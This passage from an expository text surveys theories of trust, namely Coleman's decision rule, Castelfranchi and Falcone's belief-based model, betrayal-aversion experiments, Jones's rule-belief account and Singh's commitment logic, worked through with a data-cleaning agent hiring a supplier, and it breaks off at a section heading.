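Cohen argues that if trusting someone just means judging the risk worth taking, it doesn't matter whether the banker based that judgement on the accounts, a shared background or a gut feeling. Cohen applies the same point to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable based on an expectation. On Cohen's reading, this is still a willingness to take a risk because the expected benefit justifies it, so including vulnerability in the definition doesn't by itself answer Williamson's argument.

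### Same odds, different suppliers

Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that if trust is nothing but subjective probability, then Williamson is right and the notion is redundant. But they argue that trust is more than this. Unlike risk, which is about an outcome, trust is about somebody, and it includes beliefs about that party's abilities, motives and character.

One of their examples is an anxious father whose daughter is going out accompanied by a boy from his son's school. He asks his son what the boy is like, not how probable it is that the boy will harm her, and he has no interest in the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory that starts from the probability can't explain why some facts should change that probability and others shouldn't.

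A probability alone is also a poor guide to action. Suppose X can choose among three suppliers that each deliver seven times in ten. The first is skilled and honest, but its servers keep failing. The second has excellent servers and means well, but often botches difficult records. The third could do the work perfectly, but drops jobs when better-paid ones come along.

Coleman's rule ranks the three suppliers equally and rejects them all for the urgent job, where p must exceed 0.8. But X may be able to reduce the risk by addressing its cause. Renting a backup server would help the supplier with unreliable equipment, clearer instructions would help the clumsy one, and a bonus for finishing might keep the one that chases better pay. If the right remedy raises p from 0.7 to 0.9, X's average result on the ordinary job rises from 30 to 50, so that remedy is worth up to 20, while the wrong one is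 worth nothing. Castelfranchi and Falcone mainly distinguish causes inside the trustee, such as skill and willingness, from causes in the circumstances. Their full model breaks these down into separate beliefs.

An economist could accept all this and still say that X needs only probabilities. X could store the chance that each supplier delivers under each remedy, such as a backup server, clearer instructions or a bonus, and choose from that table. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves compute trust by multiplying numbers. But unless X has tried every remedy on every supplier many times, it can't fill in the table without some idea of why each supplier fails. Their reply therefore shows that a single number isn't enough, and that a calculation like Williamson's depends on a theory of the other party, which is what they mean by trust. It doesn't show that such a theory has to produce anything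 other than probabilities.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also claim that people may decide differently at the same odds even when no remedy is available. One person may say, "I completely trust him but he cannot succeed"; another may think the task easy but doubt the man. An agent might delegate in one of these cases and refuse in the other. They give no data for this, and Coleman's rule can explain many such cases. For example, a dishonest supplier might sell X's records as well as fail to clean them, but this increases the possible loss and so raises the probability of success that the rule requires.

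The same paper mentions a limit on acceptable damage, above which an agent refuses a risk however unlikely the damage is. With a limit of 100, X would turn down the urgent job even at p = 0.99, when accepting it would leave X with 58 on average. This departs from Coleman's rule, but the refusal reflects X's attitude to large losses, not its opinion of Y. It therefore gives no reason to think that trust in Y is more than a probability.

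Stephen Marsh, a computer scientist who built early computational models of trust, raises a different objection. In *Can We See It?*, he grants that probability is a tempting way to represent trust but denies that trust is probabilistic, because people in a relationship don't flip a coin every morning to decide how to treat each other. This doesn't refute the probability view, because a subjective probability describes the trustor's uncertainty, and X can be unsure what Y will do even if Y's code is deterministic.

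Cohen's own answer to Williamson separates what trust is from the reasons for it. Cohen, much like Hawley, holds that to trust someone is to rely on their commitment. A firm can do this for calculated reasons, for instance because accepting a supplier's word is cheaper than drawing up a contract. An observer could not tell that firm apart from one that is counting on the supplier's greed.

The two cases would probably differ if circumstances changed. Suppose Y's costs rise until the job no longer pays. X should now expect Y to drop the job if it was counting on Y's hope of profit, but it has less reason to expect this if it was counting on Y's word. What X relied on therefore matters even when its estimate and payment would have been the same, which supports Castelfranchi and Falcone.

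### Sending money to strangers

If trusting is only betting, people should be as willing to rely on a partner who proves reliable half the time as to bet on a coin toss with the same stakes. Most of the evidence on whether they are comes from variations on the investment game, which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced in 1995. Each player received 10 dollars. One player could send any part of the 10 dollars to an anonymous player in another room, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the receiver decided how much to send back.

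The players met only once, so a receiver who cared only about money would return nothing, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing. But 30 of the 32 senders in the first version sent something. They sent 5.16 dollars on average and got back 4.66, so trusting strangers cost them an average of 50 cents.

These results show that people give up money with no guarantee of getting it back, but they don't show why. A sender may expect a profit, enjoy a gamble or simply want to be generous. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes how Daniel Houser and colleagues separated some of these motives in 2006. People's general attitudes to risk predicted how much they risked when a computer decided what to return, but not how much they sent to a person. Fetchenhauer and Dunning add that senders in the investment game can avoid a painful choice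 by sending half. Later experimenters therefore often allowed only a yes or a no.

### Do people want better odds from a person than from chance?

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) studied 145 students to compare risks that depended on a human partner with risks that depended on chance. A first player could take 10 dollars for certain or take a risk that would pay either 15 or 8. The player stood to gain 5 dollars or lose 2 relative to the certain 10, so under Coleman's rule, the player should take the risk if the chance of the good outcome exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

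In the trust game, a second player could give each player 15 dollars or take 22 and leave the first player 8. In the lottery, chance determined the outcome and there was no second player. The risky dictator game also left the outcome to chance but paid a passive second player the same sums as in the trust game. Bohnet and Zeckhauser could therefore separate the effect of another person's earnings from the effect of another person's choice.

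They asked each first player for the lowest chance of the good outcome at which they would take the risk. If the actual chance was at least that high, the player took the risk; otherwise the player got the 10 dollars. In theory, first players did best by answering truthfully, because their answers could not change the actual chance. That chance was about 29 per cent, the share of second players in the trust game who chose the even split, but first players did not know this when they answered.

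| What determined the outcome | Was a second player's money at stake? | First players | Mean lowest chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Chance | Yes | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The second player | Yes | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

First players demanded much better odds from a person than from chance, and the second player's earnings made no significant difference. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people dislike being betrayed, apart from losing the money, and the tendency to avoid betrayal for this reason is now called betrayal aversion. We can roughly estimate its size by treating the averages as the answers of a single person who values each dollar equally. For that person, ending with 8 dollars is worth about 7.65 dollars after bad luck but only about 4.13 after a betrayal, so the betrayal itself is about as bad as losing 3.50 dollars.

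This would produce the difference in decisions that Castelfranchi and Falcone had only assumed. Suppose X's owner would feel cheated by a dishonest supplier and count that feeling as a further loss of 40. A dishonest failure would then mean a loss of 100 instead of 60, and the threshold would rise from 0.6 to 0.71. Of the three suppliers that deliver seven times in ten, the owner would want X to hire the one with unreliable servers and reject the one that seeks better pay. Coleman's formula still works, but only if X knows the cause of a possible failure as well as its probability.

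Bohnet and Zeckhauser considered other explanations. People might dislike giving up control, find it tiresome to judge a stranger, or not want to put someone else in an awkward position. They favour betrayal costs partly because employers in other experiments paid to punish employees who had accepted a generous wage and then made little effort. This evidence is indirect because it shows that people resent a betrayal after it happens, but not that they avoid trusting because they foresee that resentment.

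Bohnet, Greig and colleagues reported similar experiments in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States in *Betrayal aversion* (2008). There too, people generally demanded better odds when the outcome depended on another person than when it depended on chance.

A later paper, *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability*, casts doubt on the measure. The same people named lower minimum odds when they faced worse prospects, though in theory a person's minimum shouldn't depend on the odds they expect. If first players expected better odds from a fellow student than from an unexplained lottery, they might have named a higher minimum for the student even without fearing betrayal.

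### Trusting against the odds

Fetchenhauer and Dunning told people the odds and asked them to make a simple decision. They first asked 77 Cornell students whether, if a stranger entrusted them with 5 dollars that had grown to 20, they would keep it all or send 10 back. They then sorted nearly all of the students into two groups, one in which 80 per cent had chosen to send back the 10 dollars and one in which 46 per cent had.

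Another 75 students then learned that their partner came from one of these groups and what their chance of a return was. They decided whether to hand over 5 dollars in the hope of getting 10, and also whether to bet 5 dollars on drawing a white ball from an urn with the same odds and prize. Coleman's rule gives a threshold of 0.5 for both decisions.

When the chance of success was 80 per cent, 77.5 per cent of the students bet on the urn and 70 per cent trusted their partner. When it was 46 per cent, only 28.6 per cent bet on the urn, but 54.3 per cent still trusted their partner, handing 5 dollars to a stranger for an average return of 4.60. The rise from 54 to 70 per cent in the trust game was not statistically significant, but the groups were small, so it could easily be real. A separate analysis found that the odds mattered more for the urn than for the partner.

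These results seem to contradict Bohnet and Zeckhauser's. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that the results differ because of how people were asked. A person who names minimum odds is still deciding what kind of game to enter, whereas a person who already has a partner must either trust that partner or refuse. In one of their earlier experiments, more than 60 per cent of people handed over their money when they already had a partner, but only about 35 per cent did when they would get a partner afterwards.

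Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, tested for betrayal aversion again in two laboratory studies with 841 participants. They varied the payoffs and made sure that people thought a loss equally likely in the trust game and the lottery. Neither study found any sign of betrayal aversion, and participants again risked their money more readily on a person than on the lottery. This is strong evidence against betrayal aversion in direct decisions about a stranger. It is weaker evidence about buyers who set their conditions in advance, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's first players did, before they have a supplier in mind.

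Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust versus Rationality* that people trust a stranger at odds they would refuse in a draw from an urn because they feel they ought to, since refusing would insult the stranger's character. In one study, they made the partner decide by tossing a coin, so the decision no longer depended on the partner's character. The share of people who handed over their money fell from 67 to 44 per cent, even though the chance of a return was slightly better. Participants also thought it less rude to keep their money when a coin would decide.

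Dunning and colleagues also report two studies in which students played a trust game and a simultaneous game with the same payoffs. In the two studies, 63 and 56 per cent of students took the risk in the trust game, but only 31 and 36 per cent did in the simultaneous game. Students were somewhat more optimistic about their partners in the trust game, but not by enough to explain the gap. Other people who read the instructions compared the simultaneous game to poker or roulette, and the trust game to doing someone a favour.

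It is less clear that these experiments tell us about trust as an attitude. Someone who expects to lose the money and hands it over out of politeness is relying on the partner without much confidence. Gambetta could say that such a person doesn't trust the partner at all, and keep his definition. The results are a bigger problem for Coleman, who wanted to explain what people do. He could count rudeness as a drawback of refusing, just as he could count betrayal as a drawback of trusting. But if a theorist adds such drawbacks only after seeing the choices, the rule will fit any result and so can't predict what people will choose.

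The rule does make a prediction if the weight given to embarrassment is fixed in advance. If the embarrassment of refusing Y is as bad for a human buyer as losing 10, refusing is worth only 10 to that buyer instead of 20. The gain from trusting rises to 50, the loss falls to 50, and the threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.5. X can refuse Y without embarrassment, so its threshold stays at 0.6. At p = 0.55, X would therefore do the job itself, while its owner, dealing with Y in person, would pay Y to do it.

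## What must an agent believe and want in order to trust, according to Castelfranchi and Falcone?

X can use Coleman's rule to decide what to do once it has a probability that Y will deliver, but the rule doesn't include a way to estimate that probability. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, X starts with a goal and a set of beliefs about Y and the circumstances. It works out how strongly it holds those beliefs and combines their strengths into a degree of trust, which it can compare with a threshold.

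Castelfranchi and Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, have worked on the model for more than twenty years. In *Principles of Trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), published in 1998, they described trust as a bet and proposed measuring it through its mental ingredients. Their 2000 paper against the probability view lists seven beliefs and gives a formula. *Trust Theory* (2010) expanded the model into a general theory. Their handbook chapter *Trust: Perspectives in Cognitive Science* (2020) still defends the model's main ideas that trust is not a single mental state, that it involves motivation as well as evaluation, and that people can trust tools as well as each other.

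### Trust in whom, for what?

Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, treat trust as a relation with five parts, written Trust(X, Y, C, τ, g): a trustor X, a trustee Y, a context C, a task τ and the trustor's goal g. In the example, X trusts Y to clean the dataset (τ) so that X will have usable data (g), with Y working on its usual servers to an agreed deadline (C). Saying only "X trusts Y" leaves out too much, because changing any part can change the trust.

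The task matters because skill at one thing may not carry over to another. In one of their examples, someone trusts a friend as a doctor and learns that the friend trusts a certain mechanic. If mechanics keep swindling the friend, the recommendation is worth little.

Whether Y can be trusted also depends on who is relying on Y. Suppose another buyer, W, has always had good work from Y and recommends Y to X. Y's skill should be much the same for any customer, but if Y works hard for W because they share an owner, X can't expect the same effort. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that X can reasonably adopt W's trust in Y only if Y has similar reasons to help both buyers.

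Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust. Without goals, an agent has nothing to gain or lose and so can't care whether Y succeeds. A logging program with no goals might predict Y's next delivery perfectly, but on this view it does not trust Y. The trustee doesn't need goals. X can trust a spell-checking library, but X's beliefs will then be about how the library behaves rather than what it intends.

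X's goal also determines what counts as success. Suppose X needs the data to train a spelling corrector. If Y fixes every misspelling, it has cleaned the file in the usual sense but made it useless to X. *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, by Herzig, Lorini, Castelfranchi and colleagues, therefore separates the belief that Y can do the action from the belief that the action would achieve X's goal.

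Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation". If X plans to collect raw data, have it cleaned and then train a program on it, X delegates by giving Y the cleaning, and trust is the state of mind that goes with doing so. The phrase better fits an agent that has decided to rely on Y than one that merely thinks well of Y.

### Seven beliefs about a supplier

Castelfranchi and Falcone list the main beliefs of a trustor as follows.

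| Belief | What X believes |
|---|---|
| Competence | Y can clean the dataset as X needs |
| Disposition | Y will actually do it |
| Dependence | X needs Y, or does better with Y than without it |
| Fulfilment | X will get clean data, thanks to Y |
| Willingness | Y has decided to do the job and intends to do it |
| Persistence | Y's intention is stable enough to last |
| Self-confidence | Y knows that it can do the job |

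The last three beliefs are about a trustee with a mind, or at least with goals and intentions of its own. If X uses a software library, X only needs to believe that the library will run as documented. But Y chooses among jobs, so X must also consider whether Y intends to do this one and whether Y might abandon it for a better offer.

Castelfranchi and Falcone include self-confidence because it is hard to trust someone who doesn't trust themselves. This also makes sense for software, because an agent Y that estimates its chance of finishing at 30 per cent may switch to a safer job at the first difficulty. A high estimate is less informative because Y may overrate itself.

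X's dependence on Y is strong if X can't get clean data without Y, for instance because only Y can read the file format. It is weak in the original example, because X could do the job itself for a gain of 20. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe weak dependence as the belief that relying on Y is better than not relying on it. Taken literally, this is circular, because X is working out its trust in Y to decide whether to rely on Y. The definition avoids this problem if the belief is only that X would do better if Y delivered, since 60 is more than 20 however likely Y is to fail.

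Castelfranchi and Falcone present the list as a description of an agent that is delegating. Dependence fits on that list because such an agent needs some reason to involve Y. X could still think Y an excellent supplier without depending on it, for example when X has no data to clean.

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish trust in somebody from "trust that" something will happen. Fulfilment is a belief about the result, and X can hold a similar belief without trusting anyone in particular. For example, if a marketplace assigns each job to an unnamed supplier, X may trust that it will get clean data without knowing which supplier to trust.

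### The supplier and its surroundings

Internal trust is trust in Y's own competence and disposition. External trust is about the conditions in which Y will work, such as whether the network stays up and whether anyone interferes. X's confidence in the result depends on both, and one can partly make up for the other. X can hire a less reliable supplier when conditions are safe, and a very reliable one may be worth hiring even when conditions are poor.

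The boundary between trust in the trustee and trust in the surroundings is not sharp. A good supplier may notice a failing server and move the job before any data is lost, so some apparent luck is skill. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore count the ability to recognise, use and create opportunities as part of internal trust. They add that confidence in the surroundings can affect confidence in the trustee. For example, if everything around Y has always gone smoothly, X may doubt whether Y could handle a breakdown.

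### Turning the beliefs into a number

To calculate a degree of trust, X gives each relevant belief a number between 0 and 1 for how credible it finds that belief. Castelfranchi and Falcone then multiply the numbers:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Opportunity stands for X's belief that circumstances will allow Y to do the job, and ability stands for X's belief that Y has the skill. The strength of X's belief that Y will do the work is intention multiplied by persistence. Opportunity is part of external trust, and the other three factors are part of internal trust.

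Dependence and Y's self-confidence are not separate factors. Dependence affects X's decision because X compares the payoff of hiring Y with that of doing the job alone. X could take Y's self-confidence into account when estimating Y's intention.

Suppose X's numbers are 0.95 for opportunity, 0.90 for ability, 0.90 for intention and 0.95 for persistence:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73

If X treats the result as the probability that Y will deliver, it can use the thresholds from Coleman's rule. The ordinary job requires 0.6, so X delegates and would gain 33 on average instead of 20. The urgent job requires 0.8, so X refuses, since it would gain only 6 on average by delegating.

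The product falls quickly as doubts accumulate. X is at least 90 per cent sure of each belief but still expects Y to fail more than one time in four. If all four numbers were equal, each would have to be about 0.88 for the ordinary job and 0.95 for the urgent one. If any number is zero, so is the product. This makes sense because Y won't clean the data without intending to, however skilled Y is.

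Keeping the factors separate also helps X see what would have to change before it could use Y for the urgent job. Y's three internal factors multiply to 0.77, so even perfect circumstances would not raise the total to 0.8. Complete certainty about Y's persistence would also fall short, but complete certainty about its ability or its intention would raise the total to 0.81. X should therefore look for better evidence of Y's ability or intention before it pays for a backup server.

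### When the possible damage is too great

Castelfranchi and Falcone think a high degree of trust should not always be enough for X to rely on Y, because X may also have a limit on acceptable damage. With a limit of 100, X would refuse the urgent job however much it trusted Y, even if success were worth a million.

They suggest that such a limit would be useful for artificial decision-makers as well as for people. One argument for it is that agents are bad at estimating very small risks. From a few dozen deliveries, X can't tell whether Y succeeds 99 per cent of the time or 99.9 per cent. If a failure would cost 10,000, the lower success rate loses an average of 90 more per order. A limit protects X's owner from mistakes that X can't detect.

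The limit also creates a sharp boundary. X might accept a risk of losing 99 but refuse a risk of losing 101 at far better odds. Castelfranchi and Falcone criticised Deutsch for a similar jump in his definition of trust. They place the jump in the decision instead, because trust comes in degrees but an agent must either delegate or not. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't help the owner choose the limit.

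The owner must also decide what the limit applies to. Suppose X divides the urgent job into two orders, each with a possible loss of 80, and gives both to Y. Neither order exceeds the limit of 100, but X loses 160 if Y goes offline. Applying the limit to everything X has at stake with one supplier would be safer.

### Where vulnerability comes in

*Trust Theory* describes four layers of trust, which are the attitude, the decision, the act, and the social relation that the act creates between the truster X and the trustee Y. The attitude consists of evaluations and expectations. Castelfranchi and Falcone say the risks to X result directly from its decision to trust Y. X can never be certain of the outcome, so deciding to rely on Y means accepting some perceived risk.

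Castelfranchi and Falcone say that X may fail to achieve its goal, lose what it has invested and find that it has given up its alternatives. Y may also harm X while X is off its guard. The vulnerability of 60 in the original example does not include this last kind of harm, such as Y selling a customer list it found in the file.

Vulnerability is therefore important in the model, but it does not constitute trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone challenge Mayer, Davis and Schoorman by asking whether trust is "only willingness, for any kind of vulnerability". In their own model, willingness to rely is part of the decision and depends on underlying beliefs. X might be willing to pay Y because it believes in Y's skill, or only because its owner likes to gamble. X might also accept the risk that Y will be late but not the risk that Y will sell X's data.

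Castelfranchi and Falcone also complain more generally that definitions of trust often leave out the trustor's goal, or list ingredients without explaining how they fit together. *Trust Theory* discusses Castaldo's survey of 72 definitions from the 1960s to the 1990s. Words for expectation occur 24 times in these definitions, those for belief 23 times and those for vulnerability 11 times. Castelfranchi and Falcone find such counts useful but say the counts can't show, for example, how a belief leads to a willingness.

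The criticism is only partly fair to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. Their definition bases willingness on an expectation and requires the expected action to be important to the trustor, which is close to requiring a goal. The remaining difference is clearest in the urgent job, where X's degree of trust is 0.73 but X won't pay. Under their definition X does not trust Y with this job, while according to Castelfranchi and Falcone X trusts Y, but not enough to delegate. Castelfranchi and Falcone's description is more useful to a designer because it separates X's opinion of Y from the size of the stakes.

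*Trust Theory* also describes a passive form of trust, which is just the expectation that the other party will do no harm. X might keep its files on a server that Y can also use, without monitoring Y, because it expects no damage. X is then vulnerable even though it has delegated nothing. Passengers who fall asleep on a train show a similar kind of trust. The description of trust as the counterpart of delegation therefore fits only what the book calls active trust, where X counts on Y to do something.

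### A supplier that takes on the buyer's goal

In the form of trust described so far, X only needs to expect that Y will do the work, whatever the reason. In *Social Trust*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2001) describe a stronger form, in which X believes that Y is benevolent or intends to adopt X's goals and interests. *Trust Theory* calls this "genuine" trust.

Y adopts X's goal if it starts to pursue that goal because X has it. If Y tidies a public dataset every Friday for its own purposes, X benefits, but Y has not adopted X's goal. When X needs the dates left in their original format, Y has no reason to leave them that way, whereas an agent that had adopted X's goal would have one.

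Falcone and Castelfranchi mention several reasons why an agent might adopt another's goals: friendship, shared values, gratitude, obligation, hierarchy, charity and payment. Hardin's supplier, which looks after a buyer's interests to keep the buyer's business, would be another case. The reason affects how far X can count on Y. If Y adopts the goal only for money, Y may drop it when somebody else offers more.

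Adoption is particularly valuable when X's instructions don't cover everything. Suppose Y finds that half the records are in a language X never mentioned. A supplier that only follows instructions might delete them as errors, while one trying to get X usable data would ask first. X can leave more decisions to the second kind of supplier if it is also competent to make them.

### Too much trust and too little

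An agent can be over-confident because it misjudges the trustee or because it takes too much risk. Suppose X estimates Y's reliability at 0.73 on the basis of forged references, but Y delivers only half the time. X will pay for the ordinary job and do worse on average than it would have done alone. The same would happen if X correctly estimated 0.5 and hired Y anyway. Castelfranchi and Falcone count both as over-confidence. Better evidence would correct the misjudgment, but an agent that takes too much risk needs a stricter threshold.

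Over-confident agents may fail to check a supplier's work, hire a supplier that can't do the job, or leave it choices it can't make. Agents with too little trust miss good partners and spend too long waiting for proof. They may also check so often that they get in the way, or write such detailed instructions that the supplier can't use its own knowledge. Overly detailed instructions are especially wasteful when X hires Y because Y knows more about cleaning data than X does.

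An agent can also have more evidence of a supplier's quality than the decision requires. If X already has enough confidence in Y for the ordinary job but keeps testing Y, X is being too cautious rather than over-confident. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise an agent to stop collecting evidence when more would not be worth the resources needed to collect it.

Under this rule, X should pay at most about 16 for a perfect forecast of whether Y would deliver, because it would save X from losing 60 in the 27 per cent of cases where Y fails. An imperfect test would be worth less. If no possible result could bring X's estimate below 0.6, the test would be worth nothing for this decision, because X would hire Y anyway.

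### Are the factors really independent?

The formula depends on Castelfranchi and Falcone's explicit assumption that the credibility of each belief is independent of the others. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their model. They say a skilled trustee can create its own opportunities, which links ability to opportunity. Falcone and Castelfranchi also argue that being relied on can make a trustee more willing and even more able, for example because it takes pride in the work and tries harder.

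The assumption doesn't matter for the ordinary job. X's four numbers imply a 5 per cent chance of bad circumstances, a 10 per cent chance that Y lacks the skill, a 10 per cent chance that it doesn't intend to do the work and a 5 per cent chance that it gives up. Y's chance of success is 0.70 if these problems never occur together and 0.90 if they overlap as much as possible. The true figure lies between these, so it is above 0.6.

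For the urgent job, X needs to know how the problems are related, because the threshold of 0.8 lies inside that range. Problems might tend to occur together if busy periods overload Y's servers and also bring Y better offers. Y would then succeed more often than the formula implies. But the most skilled suppliers may be the most likely to leave for better-paid work, so if X doesn't know how skilled a new supplier is, the formula could make X too optimistic.

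X can avoid the assumption by estimating the factors in sequence. It first estimates the chance that circumstances allow the job, then the chance that Y has the skill if they do, then the chance that Y intends to do the work if both conditions hold, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives the correct result however the factors are related. But X needs much more experience with Y for this, because it has to know how Y behaves in each combination of conditions.

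*Transitivity in Trust* replaces multiplication with an unspecified function of opportunity, ability and willingness. Falcone and Castelfranchi require only that an increase in any of the three should not reduce trust, and they leave aside how the three affect one another. This is safer but leaves much more undecided. For example, X could use the lowest of the three numbers as its degree of trust. That would be Y's willingness, 0.86 (0.90 × 0.95), and X would accept the urgent job that it rejects when it multiplies.

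### Where do the numbers come from?

Castelfranchi and Falcone say that their degree of trust is not arbitrary, because it comes from the strength of X's beliefs. They say this strength can come from X's own experience, observation, reasoning, social stereotypes, reputation and other agents' reports. The formula has no rule for combining these sources, so the programmer has to supply one, and later software based on the model does this in several ways. Castelfranchi and Falcone use "faith" for the part of trust that has no good evidence behind it. If a programmer enters 0.90 for the ability of every new supplier without evidence, that number represents faith in this sense.

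Small errors can change the decision. If each of X's four numbers is too high by 0.05, the correct result is about 0.59 instead of 0.73, and X should do even the ordinary job itself.

It is also unclear exactly what the numbers measure, because Castelfranchi and Falcone say credibility expresses both the probability of a fact and the trustor's trust in its own belief. Suppose one supplier has passed nine tests out of ten and another 900 out of 1,000. X's best estimate of ability is about 0.9 for each, but X should be much surer of the second estimate. If X lowers the first supplier's number because there is little evidence, the product is no longer a plain probability, and Coleman's threshold no longer strictly applies to it. X could avoid this by storing the amount of evidence separately.

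An ability of 0.90 could also mean two things. X may be 90 per cent sure that Y can handle every file of this kind, or it may be sure that Y can handle nine such files out of ten. Both readings give the same chance for a single order. For ten orders, the chance that Y can handle them all is 90 per cent on the first reading, but only 35 per cent on the second if the files vary independently.

In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini offer a version that orders possibilities and distinguishes plausible beliefs from certain ones. They also define comparative trust, which would let X trust one supplier more than another without giving either a score. This could be enough for X to choose between two suppliers, but not to decide whether the better one is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed 20.

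### Does trust need a goal at all?

The computer scientist Andrew Jones, of King's College London, thinks that trust requires much less than this. His paper *On the concept of trust* (2002) examines five situations in which one agent, X, trusts another, Y, and argues that two beliefs form the core of trust. X must believe that some rule applies to Y, which Jones calls the rule-belief, and that Y will follow it, which he calls the conformity-belief. His later talk, *Trust revisited*, applies this account to four situations, which can be adapted to X and Y as follows.

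| Situation | Rule-belief | Conformity-belief |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Y posts a clean public dataset every Friday | Y will do so this Friday |
| Obligation | Y must deliver because X has paid | Y will do what it must |
| Role | Professional data cleaners have to meet certain standards | Y's work will meet them |
| Information | A file that Y reports as complete ought to be complete | Y's report is true |

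In the last case, "ought" does not express a duty. Jones compares it to saying that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. If the meat isn't ready, something has gone wrong, but nobody has broken a promise.

X needs to believe both that Y is obliged to deliver and that Y will do whatever it is obliged to do, because X may be certain of the obligation and still suspect that Y will ignore it. X can conclude from the two beliefs together that Y will deliver.

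None of these beliefs requires X to want anything. Suppose X knows that Y must clean a dataset for X's main competitor, expects Y to do it and would much prefer that Y didn't. X holds both of Jones's beliefs, so on his account X trusts Y to do the job. Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that X merely predicts it. Jones recognises that some people think genuine trust requires risk or an interest in the outcome, and he shows how to add a condition about what X believes is in its interests. But he treats this condition as optional and considers intention "largely irrelevant" to the definition of trust.

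Herzig and colleagues defend the goal by arguing that it distinguishes trust from merely thinking or foreseeing that something will happen. Castelfranchi and Falcone likewise regard a well-founded prediction as a common component of trust, but do not define trust by regularities and rules alone. Ordinary usage supports them when the outcome is unwelcome. If the same thief robs a shop every Friday, the shopkeeper may be sure that the thief will come back, but would say "I trust him to come back" only as a joke.

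Jones's position is stronger when the trustor is indifferent. It seems natural to say that X trusts Y even when X has no data to clean. Herzig and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing trust that Y will act here and now from a more general, dispositional trust, which requires only that X doesn't rule out having the goal one day. This condition is so weak that it removes most of the disagreement about indifferent trustors. The two accounts still differ about results that X is sure it will never want.

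Jones could also reply that the goal is part of X's decision, not its trust. X would hold the two beliefs first and consult its goals only when deciding whether to pay. Castelfranchi and Falcone make this reply easier because they separate the attitude of trust from the decision. A designer would need to program the goal either way, since without it X could not calculate a gain or a loss, or notice that correcting every misspelling would ruin the data.

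But Jones's account can include a belief that Y owes X something, which is not among the seven beliefs. An agent built on Jones's account can record an exception to a regularity if the free public dataset fails to appear one Friday, and a violation if Y fails to deliver a dataset that X has paid for. In both cases, an agent with only the seven beliefs would find just that Y had not done what the agent expected.

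Castelfranchi and Falcone's model can treat an obligation as one reason Y is willing to act. Herzig and colleagues report that Robert Demolombe and Emiliano Lorini extended the model this way, distinguishing norm-based trust, which takes account of the trustee's obedience to norms, from goal-based trust. X would then need to store what Y is obliged to do as well as what X expects Y to do, so that after a failure X could check whether Y had broken an agreement.

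## How can an agreement, and another agent's reliance on it, be written in logic?

After a job fails, X can tell whether Y broke an agreement only if X kept one record of what Y owed it and another of what it was counting on Y to do. The computer scientist Munindar Singh gives each record its own formula, and either formula can be true without the other. C(Y, X, pay, deliver) means that Y is committed to X to deliver the clean data if X pays. T(X, Y, pay, deliver) means that X trusts Y to deliver if X pays. The order of the names differs because a commitment lists the agent that owes first, while trust lists the agent that relies on the other first.

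### What Y owes X

The general form of a commitment is C(debtor, creditor, condition, result), and the debt need not involve money. The creditor isn't always the party that benefits. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh gives the example of a shipper that commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer. The merchant is the creditor, although the customer gets the package.

A commitment changes as the parties act. *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015), a language for tracking commitments in a database, gives exact conditions for most of the changes below. The last two come from Singh's lecture slides, *Norms and Organizations* (2025).

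| What happens | State of C(Y, X, pay, deliver) |
|---|---|
| Y makes the offer | Created |
| X pays | Activated (Singh's word is "detached"): Y now owes the data unconditionally |
| Y delivers | Discharged |
| X has paid, and Y has not delivered and never will | Violated |
| X has not paid and never will | Expired |
| Y backs out | Cancelled |
| X lets Y off | Released |

Y may deliver before X pays. Delivering discharges the commitment even if X never pays, because this formula covers only what Y owes. X's duty to pay needs its own formula, C(X, Y, deliver, pay).

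It is hard for a program to observe that something will never happen, so a usable commitment needs deadlines. In an example from Singh's slides, a buyer pays for a pear on 2 June and the seller doesn't ship it. A database query then lists the order as violated on 7 June. The query is 413 lines long, but Cupid generates it from a specification of a few lines. The specification can also include a second commitment that takes effect when the seller violates the first, such as a promise to refund the buyer.

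Only the debtor can create a commitment. If X records that Y owes it a clean dataset when Y has offered nothing, Singh labels the result "Delusional!" and tells the debtor to ignore it. What counts as an offer depends on convention. In Singh's example, a merchant's price quote is usually an offer to sell, while a broker's quote for a stock only reports the last price. Companies can also agree on stricter conventions. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that buy, ship and manufacture goods for different firms. In that system, an obligation arises only after each firm confirms the same version of the terms, so an agent can't create one just by writing "accept" in a conversation.

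Castelfranchi thinks that Y is committed to X, the creditor, only if X accepts the commitment. Otherwise, if Y threatened to delete X's files, Y would owe it to X to delete them. Singh replies that Y could harm X whether or not X accepted, and that X can release Y from the commitment. Castelfranchi's rule is closer to how people talk, since people don't say that a blackmailer owes the victim the threatened harm. But Singh's is more practical for trade, because a shop's offer is valid while the customer is still thinking about it. Under Castelfranchi's rule, the shop would not be committed until the customer accepted.

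### Backing out and letting go

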